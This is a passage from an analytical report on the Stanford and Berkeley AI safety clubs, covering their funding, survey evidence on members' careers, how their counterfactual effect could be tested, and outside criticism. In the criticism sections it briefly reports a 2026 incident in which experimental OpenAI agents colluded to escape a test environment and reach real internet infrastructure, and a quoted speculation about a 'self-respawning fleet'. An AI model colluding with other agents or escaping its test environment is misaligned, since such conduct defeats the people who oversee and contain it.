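Open Philanthropy offered no mentoring or retreats at first, so it referred groups to other organisations. One was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local and university groups and has a team that advises student organisers and holds retreats for them. Another was the Global Challenges Project, which runs three-day workshops on existential risk and pays students' expenses. The Post reported that the project wrote on its homepage that visitors were right to be sceptical of its claims. A club could therefore get money, advice and training from the wider movement without help from the effective altruism group on its campus. The number of SAIA and BASIS members who used these services is unknown.

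The funding is now more separate. Effective altruism groups apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had funded them before 2022, and Kairos accepts only groups that work on AI safety or policy. Some overlap remains. On one funding form, Kairos asks applicants whether they have taken part in two of the Centre's programmes for organisers, presumably because some have. *Pathfinder Fellowship*, an entry on the movement's opportunities board, lists greater engagement with effective altruism as one of the fellowship's routes to impact, though applicants need no interest in the movement.

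Ogar's notice also lists Coefficient Giving among the places where recent Pathfinder participants have found work. A student might therefore run a club with money that originally came from Coefficient Giving, then get a job there and help decide which clubs to fund.

Neither club seems to need its campus effective altruism group for money any more. SAIA may still get some members from Stanford EA, but neither group has published a count. Both clubs would probably be hurt more if Coefficient Giving changed its funding priorities, since that could reduce Kairos's budget and leave them to find another sponsor. A basic reading group would likely survive, because its undergraduate organisers already work unpaid and an ordinary student society can raise a few thousand dollars for food and books. Research projects with large computing bills would be much harder to keep going.

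## How many researchers came out of them

Neither SAIA nor BASIS seems to have published how many of its members went on to work in AI safety. Open Philanthropy has twice asked people in the field what influenced their careers, and MATS and Kairos track their own former participants. Their figures also cover many other campuses, and most come from people who stayed in the field.

### Careers on the public record

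Six people with links to the two campuses, or to the research programmes that began there, have publicly documented careers. Their names appear in organisers' posts, a careers guide and a funder's collection of testimonials. These sources mostly mention people who stayed in the field, so they don't show how many others left.

| Person | First known contact with AI safety or effective altruism | Link to the campuses or programmes | Later work |
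|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Mukobi | Effective altruism, before he led Stanford EA | Founded SAIA | Research on technical AI governance |
| Aaron Scher | – | Helped pass Stanford's SPAR materials to BASIS | Researcher at MIRI |
| Jake McKinnon | – | Led Stanford EA | 80,000 Hours |
| Aric Floyd | A search for effective charities, in his late teens | Knew Stanford EA's leaders but never had time to get involved | Hosts the video series AI in Context |
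| Ryan Kidd | Online writing about rationality and AI, at school | Joined the MATS pilot | Co-leads MATS |
| Marius Hobbhahn | A copy of *Superintelligence*, in his first week at university | MATS scholar and SPAR mentor in 2023 | Founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception |

The account of McKinnon's career comes from *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The accounts of Floyd, Kidd and Hobbhahn come from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), which argues that more people should do this kind of recruiting and training. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds much of this work.

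None of the six is known to have first heard of AI safety from SAIA or BASIS. Mukobi could not have, since he founded SAIA. Hobbhahn had chosen his degrees to prepare for safety work and was partway through a doctorate when he joined MATS. He told Bergal that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. The programme therefore seems to have changed what he did in the field rather than bringing him into it.

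Stanford students probably had their largest effect through MATS. Bergal and 80,000 Hours say that full-time Stanford students started it on the side. This was before SAIA, the AI safety club, existed, so MATS was a result of student organising at Stanford more than of the club.

Better testimony about what a club can do for its members comes from the Harvard AI Safety Team. Adam Kaufman thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. He joined the club's reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, at a retreat. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. He thinks a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub was probably decisive for the job. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, gave the most credit to club members who noticed him and kept prompting him to apply for things.

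SAIA and BASIS also ran reading groups and held a retreat with researchers, so some of their members may well have similar stories. None of the nine people whose testimonials Bergal published belonged to either club, and she acknowledges that she cherry-picked the testimonials to some extent.

### What people in the field credit

Advocates of university groups usually cite Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. It covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. They had no list to choose from, and some named a partner or their own curiosity.

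| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, taken online | 5 | 2% |

University groups came first partly because the staff put them all into one category and gave each author a separate one. The six authors in the full results (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander) received 101 mentions in total. Some respondents must have named more than one, so the number of people who named at least one of them could be below or above 82. Bergal called the categories somewhat subjective.

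Each respondent could also name up to four influences. If everyone named four, the university groups received 82 of 1,316 mentions, or about 6%. A quarter of respondents thought a group was among their main influences, which is a much weaker claim than that a quarter owe their careers to one.

Bergal doesn't give a response rate. The staff found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly by asking for names from organisations that recruit and train people for the field, which are likely to think first of people they helped. Respondents also knew that a funder of these programmes was asking. Bergal raises both problems and says her team tries to correct for them when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected and probably too high for the field as a whole.

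The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and Stanford's SAIA and Berkeley's BASIS only started during 2022, so most of the university groups that respondents had in mind must have been older. Bergal also notes that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than directly. The survey is therefore decent evidence that groups like Stanford EA influenced careers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a separate AI safety club does this better.

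An earlier survey supports the same reading. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy invited people to take part whom its staff and advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports up to 217 answers to each question. Respondents estimated how much various organisations, writings and groups had increased the good they expected to do. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40% to 55% of the credit given to local and university groups.

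Stanford's share of the total credit was small, because groups and online discussion platforms together received only 10% to 20% of it. The four universities together received at most 11% of the total. Rose didn't name Berkeley among the leading groups. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, and they concerned longtermist work in general, not only AI safety.

Rose also acknowledged that the answers were mostly about successes. They largely left out people who started towards this work and then turned away, and anyone a group had put off completely.

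### The claim about Berkeley's club

*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, July 2026) names BASIS, along with the groups at Harvard and MIT, among "some of the field's strongest talent pipelines". Chin and Rodskog lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative and have both founded a group at another university, so they have firsthand experience of the work but also need to persuade readers of its value.

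In the body of the post, they give two general reasons to value university groups. They cite the 2023 survey for its ranking, without the 25% figure, and they say talented students often go from vague interest to a full-time job within six to 12 months. Neither reason is specific to BASIS, and they don't say how many of its members became researchers.

The claim may still be true. BASIS got 17 Berkeley students into supervised research in its first year, and several safety organisations are a short walk or train ride from campus. But the location makes the club's contribution harder to judge. A Berkeley student interested in AI safety can meet researchers at the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence or at a public talk, and is more likely than most to find the field without a club. A group at a remote college might produce fewer researchers, but a larger share of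 them might not have entered the field without it. To support the claim, BASIS could publish how many people completed its programmes each year and what they were doing two years later.

### Where MATS and SPAR participants went

MATS has the most detailed record. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and received 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities.

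The resulting total of 78% is uncertain because only 46% of alumni responded. That rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form.

The independent research category includes people with a grant and a research plan, and might include people who are between jobs and still reading papers. Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer.

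The 1.4% leaves out two alumni who worked on capabilities but answered the survey too late to be included in the statistics. They are among three alumni MATS lists in such jobs, a number it corrected from five because the other two had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered. In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who referred to MATS graduates as "our alumni" said its long-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to one. The two ratios may use different definitions, and some alumni will have changed jobs in between. The difference is also what one would expect if alumni who moved to capabilities had been slow to answer a survey about alignment careers.

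A ratio of eight to one is still a strong result if the aim is to enlarge the safety field. Other readers of the post doubted that a head count is the right measure. One argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded as a result of earlier efforts to interest people in extinction risk, and that if those companies are counted, the recruiting has probably done net harm. Bergal replied that recruiters would then also have to be credited with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk, and that without that movement the world would be facing the same technology less prepared.

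In its latest figure, on the application page for summer 2027, MATS reports that 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for people who finished before 2025, and 527 alumni in total. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field, because the newer figure includes recent graduates who may still be studying or looking for work. At most 527 people finished before 2026, so 75% of them is at most 395 people.

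That category is broad. It closely follows the programme's current full name, Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and would presumably include security engineers and operations managers as well as researchers. MATS also doesn't break the number down by where people studied, so the 395 can't be attributed to Stanford or Berkeley.

MATS received 123 replies to a further survey in the third quarter of 2025. According to the unsigned analysis, the results should be treated as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis is also inconsistent. In its table, between 83% and 100% of each round's respondents work at an AI safety organisation, but the figure in its summary is 50% to 80% or more. The summary also ranks contacts and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, although more respondents chose research or technical skill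 (32) than a stronger CV (30) or professional connections (24).

There is less data on what SPAR's participants went on to do. For its spring 2026 round, SPAR gave examples of what past participants had achieved, including prizes at its own demo day and jobs in AI safety, but didn't give the share of participants who had achieved them. In autumn 2025, Kairos reported that it had trained more than 600 people across its programmes in a year and helped "dozens" into AI safety roles.

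By September 2026 Kairos had a more exact figure of around 80 former participants in full-time safety jobs. That is about 13% of 600 people, though the total is larger because Kairos had trained others since. Kairos called the number conservative because it counted only organisations it considered committed to AI safety. Many SPAR participants are also undergraduates who couldn't yet take a full-time job without dropping out, though Kairos says more of them are now dropping out to do so.

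Much of the gap between 75% and 13% probably existed before participants started, because MATS took 15% of applicants in 2023, most of them graduates ready to start a career. The percentages therefore don't show that MATS is nearly six times as effective.

Kairos also now expects the people it judges most promising to need five to nine months before they do useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. This group is roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of student organisers. Most organisers who have been through the Pathfinder fellowship have gone on to pursue research, according to 80,000 Hours, which regrets this because it thinks the field has a greater shortage of people to run programmes than of researchers.

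### What would have happened anyway

In a hypothetical example, 100 students join a reading group and 10 of them later enter the field, but six of those 10 would have entered it anyway. The group's counterfactual effect, meaning the number of people who entered the field because of it, is four, although an organiser who counts alumni in the field would accurately report 10.

Nobody can observe what the same students would have done without the group, so people use substitute comparisons, most of which overestimate how many students became researchers because of it. All the figures below are also invented.

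| Method | What it finds | Apparent effect per 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Count members who entered the field | 10 of 100 | 10 |
| Compare members with ordinary students | 1 of 100 ordinary students entered | 9 |
| Compare members with rejected applicants | 3 of 100 rejected applicants entered | 7 |
| Survey members, and 40 reply | 9 of the 40 are in the field | 22.5 |
| Compare the same students with and without the group | 6 of 100 would have entered | 4 |

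A comparison with ordinary students is unreliable because people who choose to spend an evening a week reading about AI risk were already more likely to work on it. Kaufman, for example, was worried about superintelligence before he went to Harvard.

Rejected applicants are a better comparison group because they also wanted to join. But organisers try to admit the people most likely to succeed, and the better they are at this, the more the comparison overstates the programme's effect. In the example, selection accounts for three of the seven apparent recruits. This bias matters little for an open reading group but a great deal for MATS.

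The survey overstates success because nine of the 10 people who entered the field replied, compared with 31 of the 90 who didn't enter it. Even a response rate of 40% can more than double the apparent success rate. A survey also misses harm. If one of the other 90 members would have become a researcher but disliked the group and gave up on the subject, the net effect falls from four to three, and that person is unlikely to answer the organisers' emails. 80,000 Hours thinks one bad impression rarely puts someone off for good, but acknowledges that people who don't get involved are hard to survey.

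An alternative is to ask participants what they would have done otherwise, as MATS did in 2023, but many can't know. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, listed several influences for Bergal: a Harry Potter fan novel at 14, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. He had expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a trading firm's offer. Several organisations could fairly count him as a success, and if they all do, their combined total will include him several times.

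Several programs may already be counting the same people. 80,000 Hours estimated that over a thousand people worked full-time in the field in 2025. It also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. The dates differ and the field has grown, but unless BlueDot trained almost everyone, many of its alumni must also be on the lists of MATS, Kairos or a university group.

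80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with nearly 100 of those careers, supposing that the courses made each person around 10% more likely to join. The arithmetic is sound. If a course raises someone's chance of joining from 10% to 11%, one in 11 of those who join do so because of the course, or about 91 in 1,000. But the 10% is an assumption. At 2% the answer would be about 20 careers, and at 50% about 333.

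Many programmes may also bring forward careers that would have happened anyway. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford had sped things up by about six months. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni told MATS that it had accelerated a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. If the four extra people in the invented example would all have joined a year later, the group has added four years of work to the field rather than four careers.

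Training an extra person also doesn't always produce an extra researcher. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimated that about 2,000 people would go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, twice 80,000 Hours' figure for the whole field a year earlier. If jobs are limited, some of a club's recruits will take jobs that other candidates would have filled. The gain is then the difference between the recruit and the other candidate. 80,000 Hours argues that this difference is often large because few applicants have the skills employers want, which favours programmes that find exceptional people over those that find many.

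### What a fair test would need

Open Philanthropy's surveys had no comparison group, and the alumni figures from MATS and Kairos cover only people they had trained. Kairos comes closest to making up for the lack of a comparison group, since it surveys participants before and after its programmes. Those surveys can show whether participants' plans changed, but not whether they would have changed without the programme. A student could easily have become more interested in AI safety between 2022 and 2026 just by reading the news.

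The cleanest solution would be for a programme with more good applicants than places to admit the clearly outstanding ones, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the rest. Evaluators would decide in advance which jobs count, then look up everyone in the draw after two and five years, including those who lost or dropped out. Public professional profiles would work better than a survey, because people who left the field have profiles too. Some of those who lost the draw would join another programme, but that is part of what would have happened without this one.

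The main obstacle to a trial is the number of people it needs. If 10% of those admitted enter the field and 6% of those turned away do, as in the invented example, a trial needs about 720 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A hundred students finished SAIA's discussions in its first year. At that rate, the club would take more than seven years to teach 720, and it would have to turn away as many willing students as it taught. SPAR expects well over 500 participants a round, so it could reach that size within a few rounds, depending on how many places it filled by lottery.

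MATS could use its existing admissions records to estimate its effect on applicants' careers. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS used language models to screen and score them. The top 600 or so went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off at 600 should be almost equally able, so a later difference in their careers would probably come from the chance to apply to mentors. However, four in five of those above the cut-off got no offer, which would make any effect hard to see. Comparing the last people to get an offer with the first on the waiting list would be more direct, but the sample would be much smaller.

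For the clubs, it may make more sense to randomise universities than students. Chin and Rodskog list 36 priority universities that have no group. If they approached these in random order, the universities still waiting would serve as a comparison for those already approached. This would also capture the effect on students who are influenced by a club but never join it, though each campus would produce so few researchers that the results might take a decade. It couldn't show what effect SAIA and BASIS had in 2022, but their organisers could still use the original sign-up lists to find out what everyone on them went on to do.

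## What outside reporters and scholars criticise

Several outside reporters and scholars think donors and campus groups have promoted one view of AI, that it may escape human control and kill everyone, well beyond what the evidence supports.

### The Washington Post investigation

In July 2023, The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's investigation "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Tiku spoke to Mukobi and to Edwards and Luby, who taught the extinction class. She also quoted Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher who studies the AI safety community. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, sent a statement.

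Tiku documented the clubs' funding and growth well. According to the Anchorage Daily News, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy was paying many of their leaders. She also found that Mukobi's founding plan called for organisers to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the club's reputation. By "unaligned" he presumably meant professors who didn't already share the club's concerns. He also planned to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, so he wasn't hiding the club from them. But if a club doesn't seek out sceptical professors, its members are less likely to hear an expert tell them they are wrong.

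Tiku's explanation for the students' interest is less well supported. She described donors who had worked to push "doomsayers" from the margins of the technology industry into the mainstream, but ChatGPT also came out during this period, and she reported that discussion of AI safety had exploded since then. A reader could easily overestimate how much the donors' money contributed to the fixation in the headline. Mukobi was the only student organiser she quoted, and she quoted nobody who had heard the club's pitch and turned it down. The investigation is therefore much better evidence of what donors and organisers were trying to do than of how they changed students' beliefs.

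### Whether the claims are scientific

Tiku attributed her most serious charge to unnamed critics, who said the movement's claims could sound closer to religion than research. Their argument seems to be this:

1. A claim about the world deserves weight in proportion to the evidence for it.
2. The case for rogue AI rests on thought experiments about systems that don't exist, such as a machine that destroys humanity in order to make paper clips.
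3. The case therefore deserves little weight, and doesn't justify recruiting students on a large scale.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast apparently from spring 2024, Ahmed added that the community defined safety so loosely that it was hard to point to any measurable sign that a system had become safer. She also wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, which will be 2027 at the earliest.

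In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price called the Post's article dismissive. Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is not a neutral reader. His title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Levine made a similar point by comparing AI with pandemics, which many people also considered theoretical until the coronavirus.

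Both replies address the third step but not the second. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, the principle gives little guidance on how much of a career a student should devote to the risk. Luby, an epidemiologist with professional experience of rare disasters, nevertheless seemed to find the arguments persuasive.

The second step has since become much harder to defend, because people who worry about AI systems evading control can now point to a case in which some did. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had colluded to escape a test environment and gain unauthorised access to real internet infrastructure. This description comes from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the Stanford Review article hostile to the movement.

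In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The newspaper cited no survey for "most", and the article appeared three months before the Hugging Face incident. But that incident is better evidence about whether AI agents can escape a test environment than about whether they could, or would, kill everyone.

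A more limited criticism is about the quality of the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, when scientists were too ready to see what they hoped for. It takes the risk seriously, but raises the concern that a small, close-knit group, whose papers share many authors, is reading too much into what its models do. Student groups could respond fairly easily by assigning the paper.

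### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Gebru told Tiku, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists said the movement had drawn attention away from racist mortgage algorithms and from models that use artists' work without payment, and had drowned out calls for remedies.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the general argument from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

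- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the first effect. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the boom and the growing worry. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Many academics, politicians and campaigners with no company to protect had signed the same public statement on extinction risk as the executives. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety.

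*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Each participant read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms.

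That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but it offers little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift even if public concern does not. Foundation money and legislative time are both limited. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist. She said AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

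Students also usually have only one career at a time, so a club could take people away from Gebru's cause. That would happen only if its members would otherwise have worked on algorithmic discrimination rather than in, for example, finance. The MATS scholars of 2023 mostly named research, study or technology jobs as their alternatives. Neither campus club seems to have asked its members what they would have done without it.

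Levine agreed that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but said it had the same root as the larger danger, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. This may be true of a biased mortgage algorithm, but a model trained on unpaid artists' work, Gebru's other example, may be doing exactly what the company wanted.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini take the idea of a common field further in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), arguing against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. If they are right, a reading group that presents itself as covering AI safety but discusses only catastrophe is teaching only part of the subject. Research is still divided, however. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics research as two largely parallel tracks.

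Levine had also justified Open Philanthropy's choice by saying that others paid too little attention to the theoretical risks. Ahmed noted that 80,000 Hours used to make the same case, and said in the podcast that AI safety had since received so much money that it was no longer neglected. Her objection is stronger now, and as the clubs and their donors persuade more people to worry about AI, they can rely less on neglect as a reason to recruit students.

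### Whether forums can replace expert review

Edwards noticed that people who posted on the movement's online forums often revised their text in response to comments, which made the forums a little like peer review. He liked the writing but said it avoided the precision that comes from having experts check an idea, and he described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

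Edwards's objection depends on who checks the posts. A technical claim is easier to trust once qualified people with no stake in it have tried to find its faults. Forum readers tend to share a writer's assumptions, so they may correct the details but miss a mistake they all share. A student who learns the subject from these posts will probably learn the mistake too. Edwards had served on the United Nations' main climate panel, where drafts go through several rounds of review, and he was impatient with what Tiku called dorm-room musings.

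People in the field reply that conventional review is too slow and often poor. According to Transformer, even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research likened to three years in other fields. Enough overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to review papers that ICML expanded its published ethics rules to condemn the practice. Researchers across machine learning, not just in AI safety, now post their papers before review.

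The AI safety field is more unusual in how it chooses its critics. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, a writer must first earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the outlet Transformer, helped to build this small community, which makes Transformer's criticism of it more credible.

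University review has its own biases. Ahmed's study of the AI safety community appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, also distrusted mainstream computer science. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports their argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what the field can publish. More peer review would not solve that problem if the reviewers came from those industrialists' companies.

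Both campuses have partly answered Edwards's objection. SPAR teams now send work to major conferences, and Stanford's computer science department created a course of its own, which Edwards welcomed. His own view had also shifted slightly by July 2023. ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety, though climate change still worried him more.

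The 2026 incident doesn't refute his forecast that people would stay in control for at least 20 years, because escaping from a test is far easier than taking over the world's computers. But the newsletter Platformer quoted someone who argued that agents able to run "a self-respawning fleet" on Hugging Face's machines might also have been able to establish themselves inside OpenAI, though that person doubted they had. Even so, the forecast looks much less reliable than it did in 2023.

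### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Ahmed worked with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes two projects, one on how the AI safety community produces knowledge and another on what people who work on alignment do. The interviews Ahmed discusses seem to belong mainly to the second.

For the first project, which began in 2022, the researchers examined the community's forums and career advice, its forecasts, its research and its prize competitions. Ahmed said they started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's short-lived foundation, to find out who was doing AI safety work. This is a reasonable way to map a network, but it is likely to over-represent people with close ties to effective altruism, because the fund was part of that movement. The method also can't show how many people in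 the field hold a particular belief.

The researchers concluded that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, because forums and career advice bring in newcomers, some of whom write research that other members recommend to the next newcomers. Members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching people outside the community.

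The study opens by illustrating this process with a hypothetical computer science undergraduate who joins a student club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. The researchers say this is close to a real career path, and SAIA did give away the same book until early 2023. But clubs are not one of the four parts of the community the researchers examined, so the study is better evidence about the community around a club like SAIA or BASIS than about what happens in its meetings.

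In the podcast, Ahmed said that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest" and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Many seemed to want a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma. She criticised universities more harshly, citing students' requests for alignment courses as one sign of how quickly institutions had fallen for hype. More recently, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* presented her view that stories about AI are political artefacts that influence what governments fund and what journalists write. That view also applies to the story that AI safety is mostly hype.

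The study and the Post investigation are not fully independent. Ahmed told Overthink that her team's work had partly inspired the newspaper's reporting on campuses, and Tiku quoted her in the article. The agreement between the study and the investigation is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### The Stanford Review's allegation

In the Stanford Review on October 29, 2026, Wang accused Silicon Valley's effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang argued that they had exploited the Hugging Face incident, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. About 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the letter on July 28, a week after the incident became public. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

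Wang documented several ties, most of them from public records:

| Person or group | Documented tie | Why it is weak evidence of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight | Director in 2024–25 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | FTX collapsed in 2022, before he held the post |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight | Worked at the Roots of Progress Institute; gave to a political committee financed largely by a group that Anthropic funds | The institute promotes technological progress, and a donation shows only what policy he supports |
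| Encode AI | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | The same fund once gave money to SERI |
| Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, members of Congress who introduced AI bills on July 23 | Anthropic was among their largest campaign contributors | AI companies have reason to give to anyone who writes AI law |

These ties mean that many of the people involved probably knew one another and held similar views. Wang inferred premeditation from the ties. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so he had been working on the subject before the incident, as legislators often do. A security failure of that size would probably have led to bills and an open letter even without a central plan.

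Much of the advocacy was public anyway. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* urged AI companies to say openly that they supported a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he wasn't after money, though it doesn't rule out a political motive.

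The accusation also predated Wang's article. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In September 2026, a month before Wang's article, the newsletter Obsolete dismissed claims about Coxon's resignation as conspiracy theories. Hedley, Adler and Encode do not appear to have answered Wang in public.

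Wang traced ties between the letter's organisers and effective altruism, but did not include SAIA or BASIS among them. He targets professionals, politicians and donors.

Williams (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy" with the companies. Williams cites Anthropic as a reason the movement won't stop AI, whereas Wang cites it as evidence of a campaign to slow AI down.

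People who want a slowdown also disagree about what it should involve, which suggests that effective altruists are not successfully coordinating a single message. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for companies to pace their work but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

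### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Tiku traced the idea of rogue AI to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". This part of the 2023 criticism has aged the worst. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when Amodei asked the leading AI companies to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated the proposal as an ordinary question of foreign policy. The White House pushed back, so governments are far from united, but a student who raises the subject today is discussing a current political dispute.

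This agreement doesn't prove the forecast, and some of it may come from the recruiting that the critics objected to. According to Tiku, Open Philanthropy wanted young people to join the top companies and argue for change from the inside. If some of them later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, their signatures are partly a result of that strategy, so they aren't independent support for it. This doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were famous long before any student club could have recruited them, or to the Hugging Face incident, which was an event rather than an opinion.

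Funding remains a problem. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, and federal agencies showed little interest in funding alignment research. Some donors have ties to the companies that this research is supposed to check. Dustin Moskovitz, the philanthropist behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's move into AI, is married to one of Anthropic's founders.

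Concentrated funding can do harm even if every donor is sincere, because students train for the work that donors support. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that academics were taking up the field partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Mechanistic interpretability was also a common subject for MATS projects. By late 2025, Google DeepMind was scaling back some of its work in the field.

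## What participants and organisers criticise in campus recruiting

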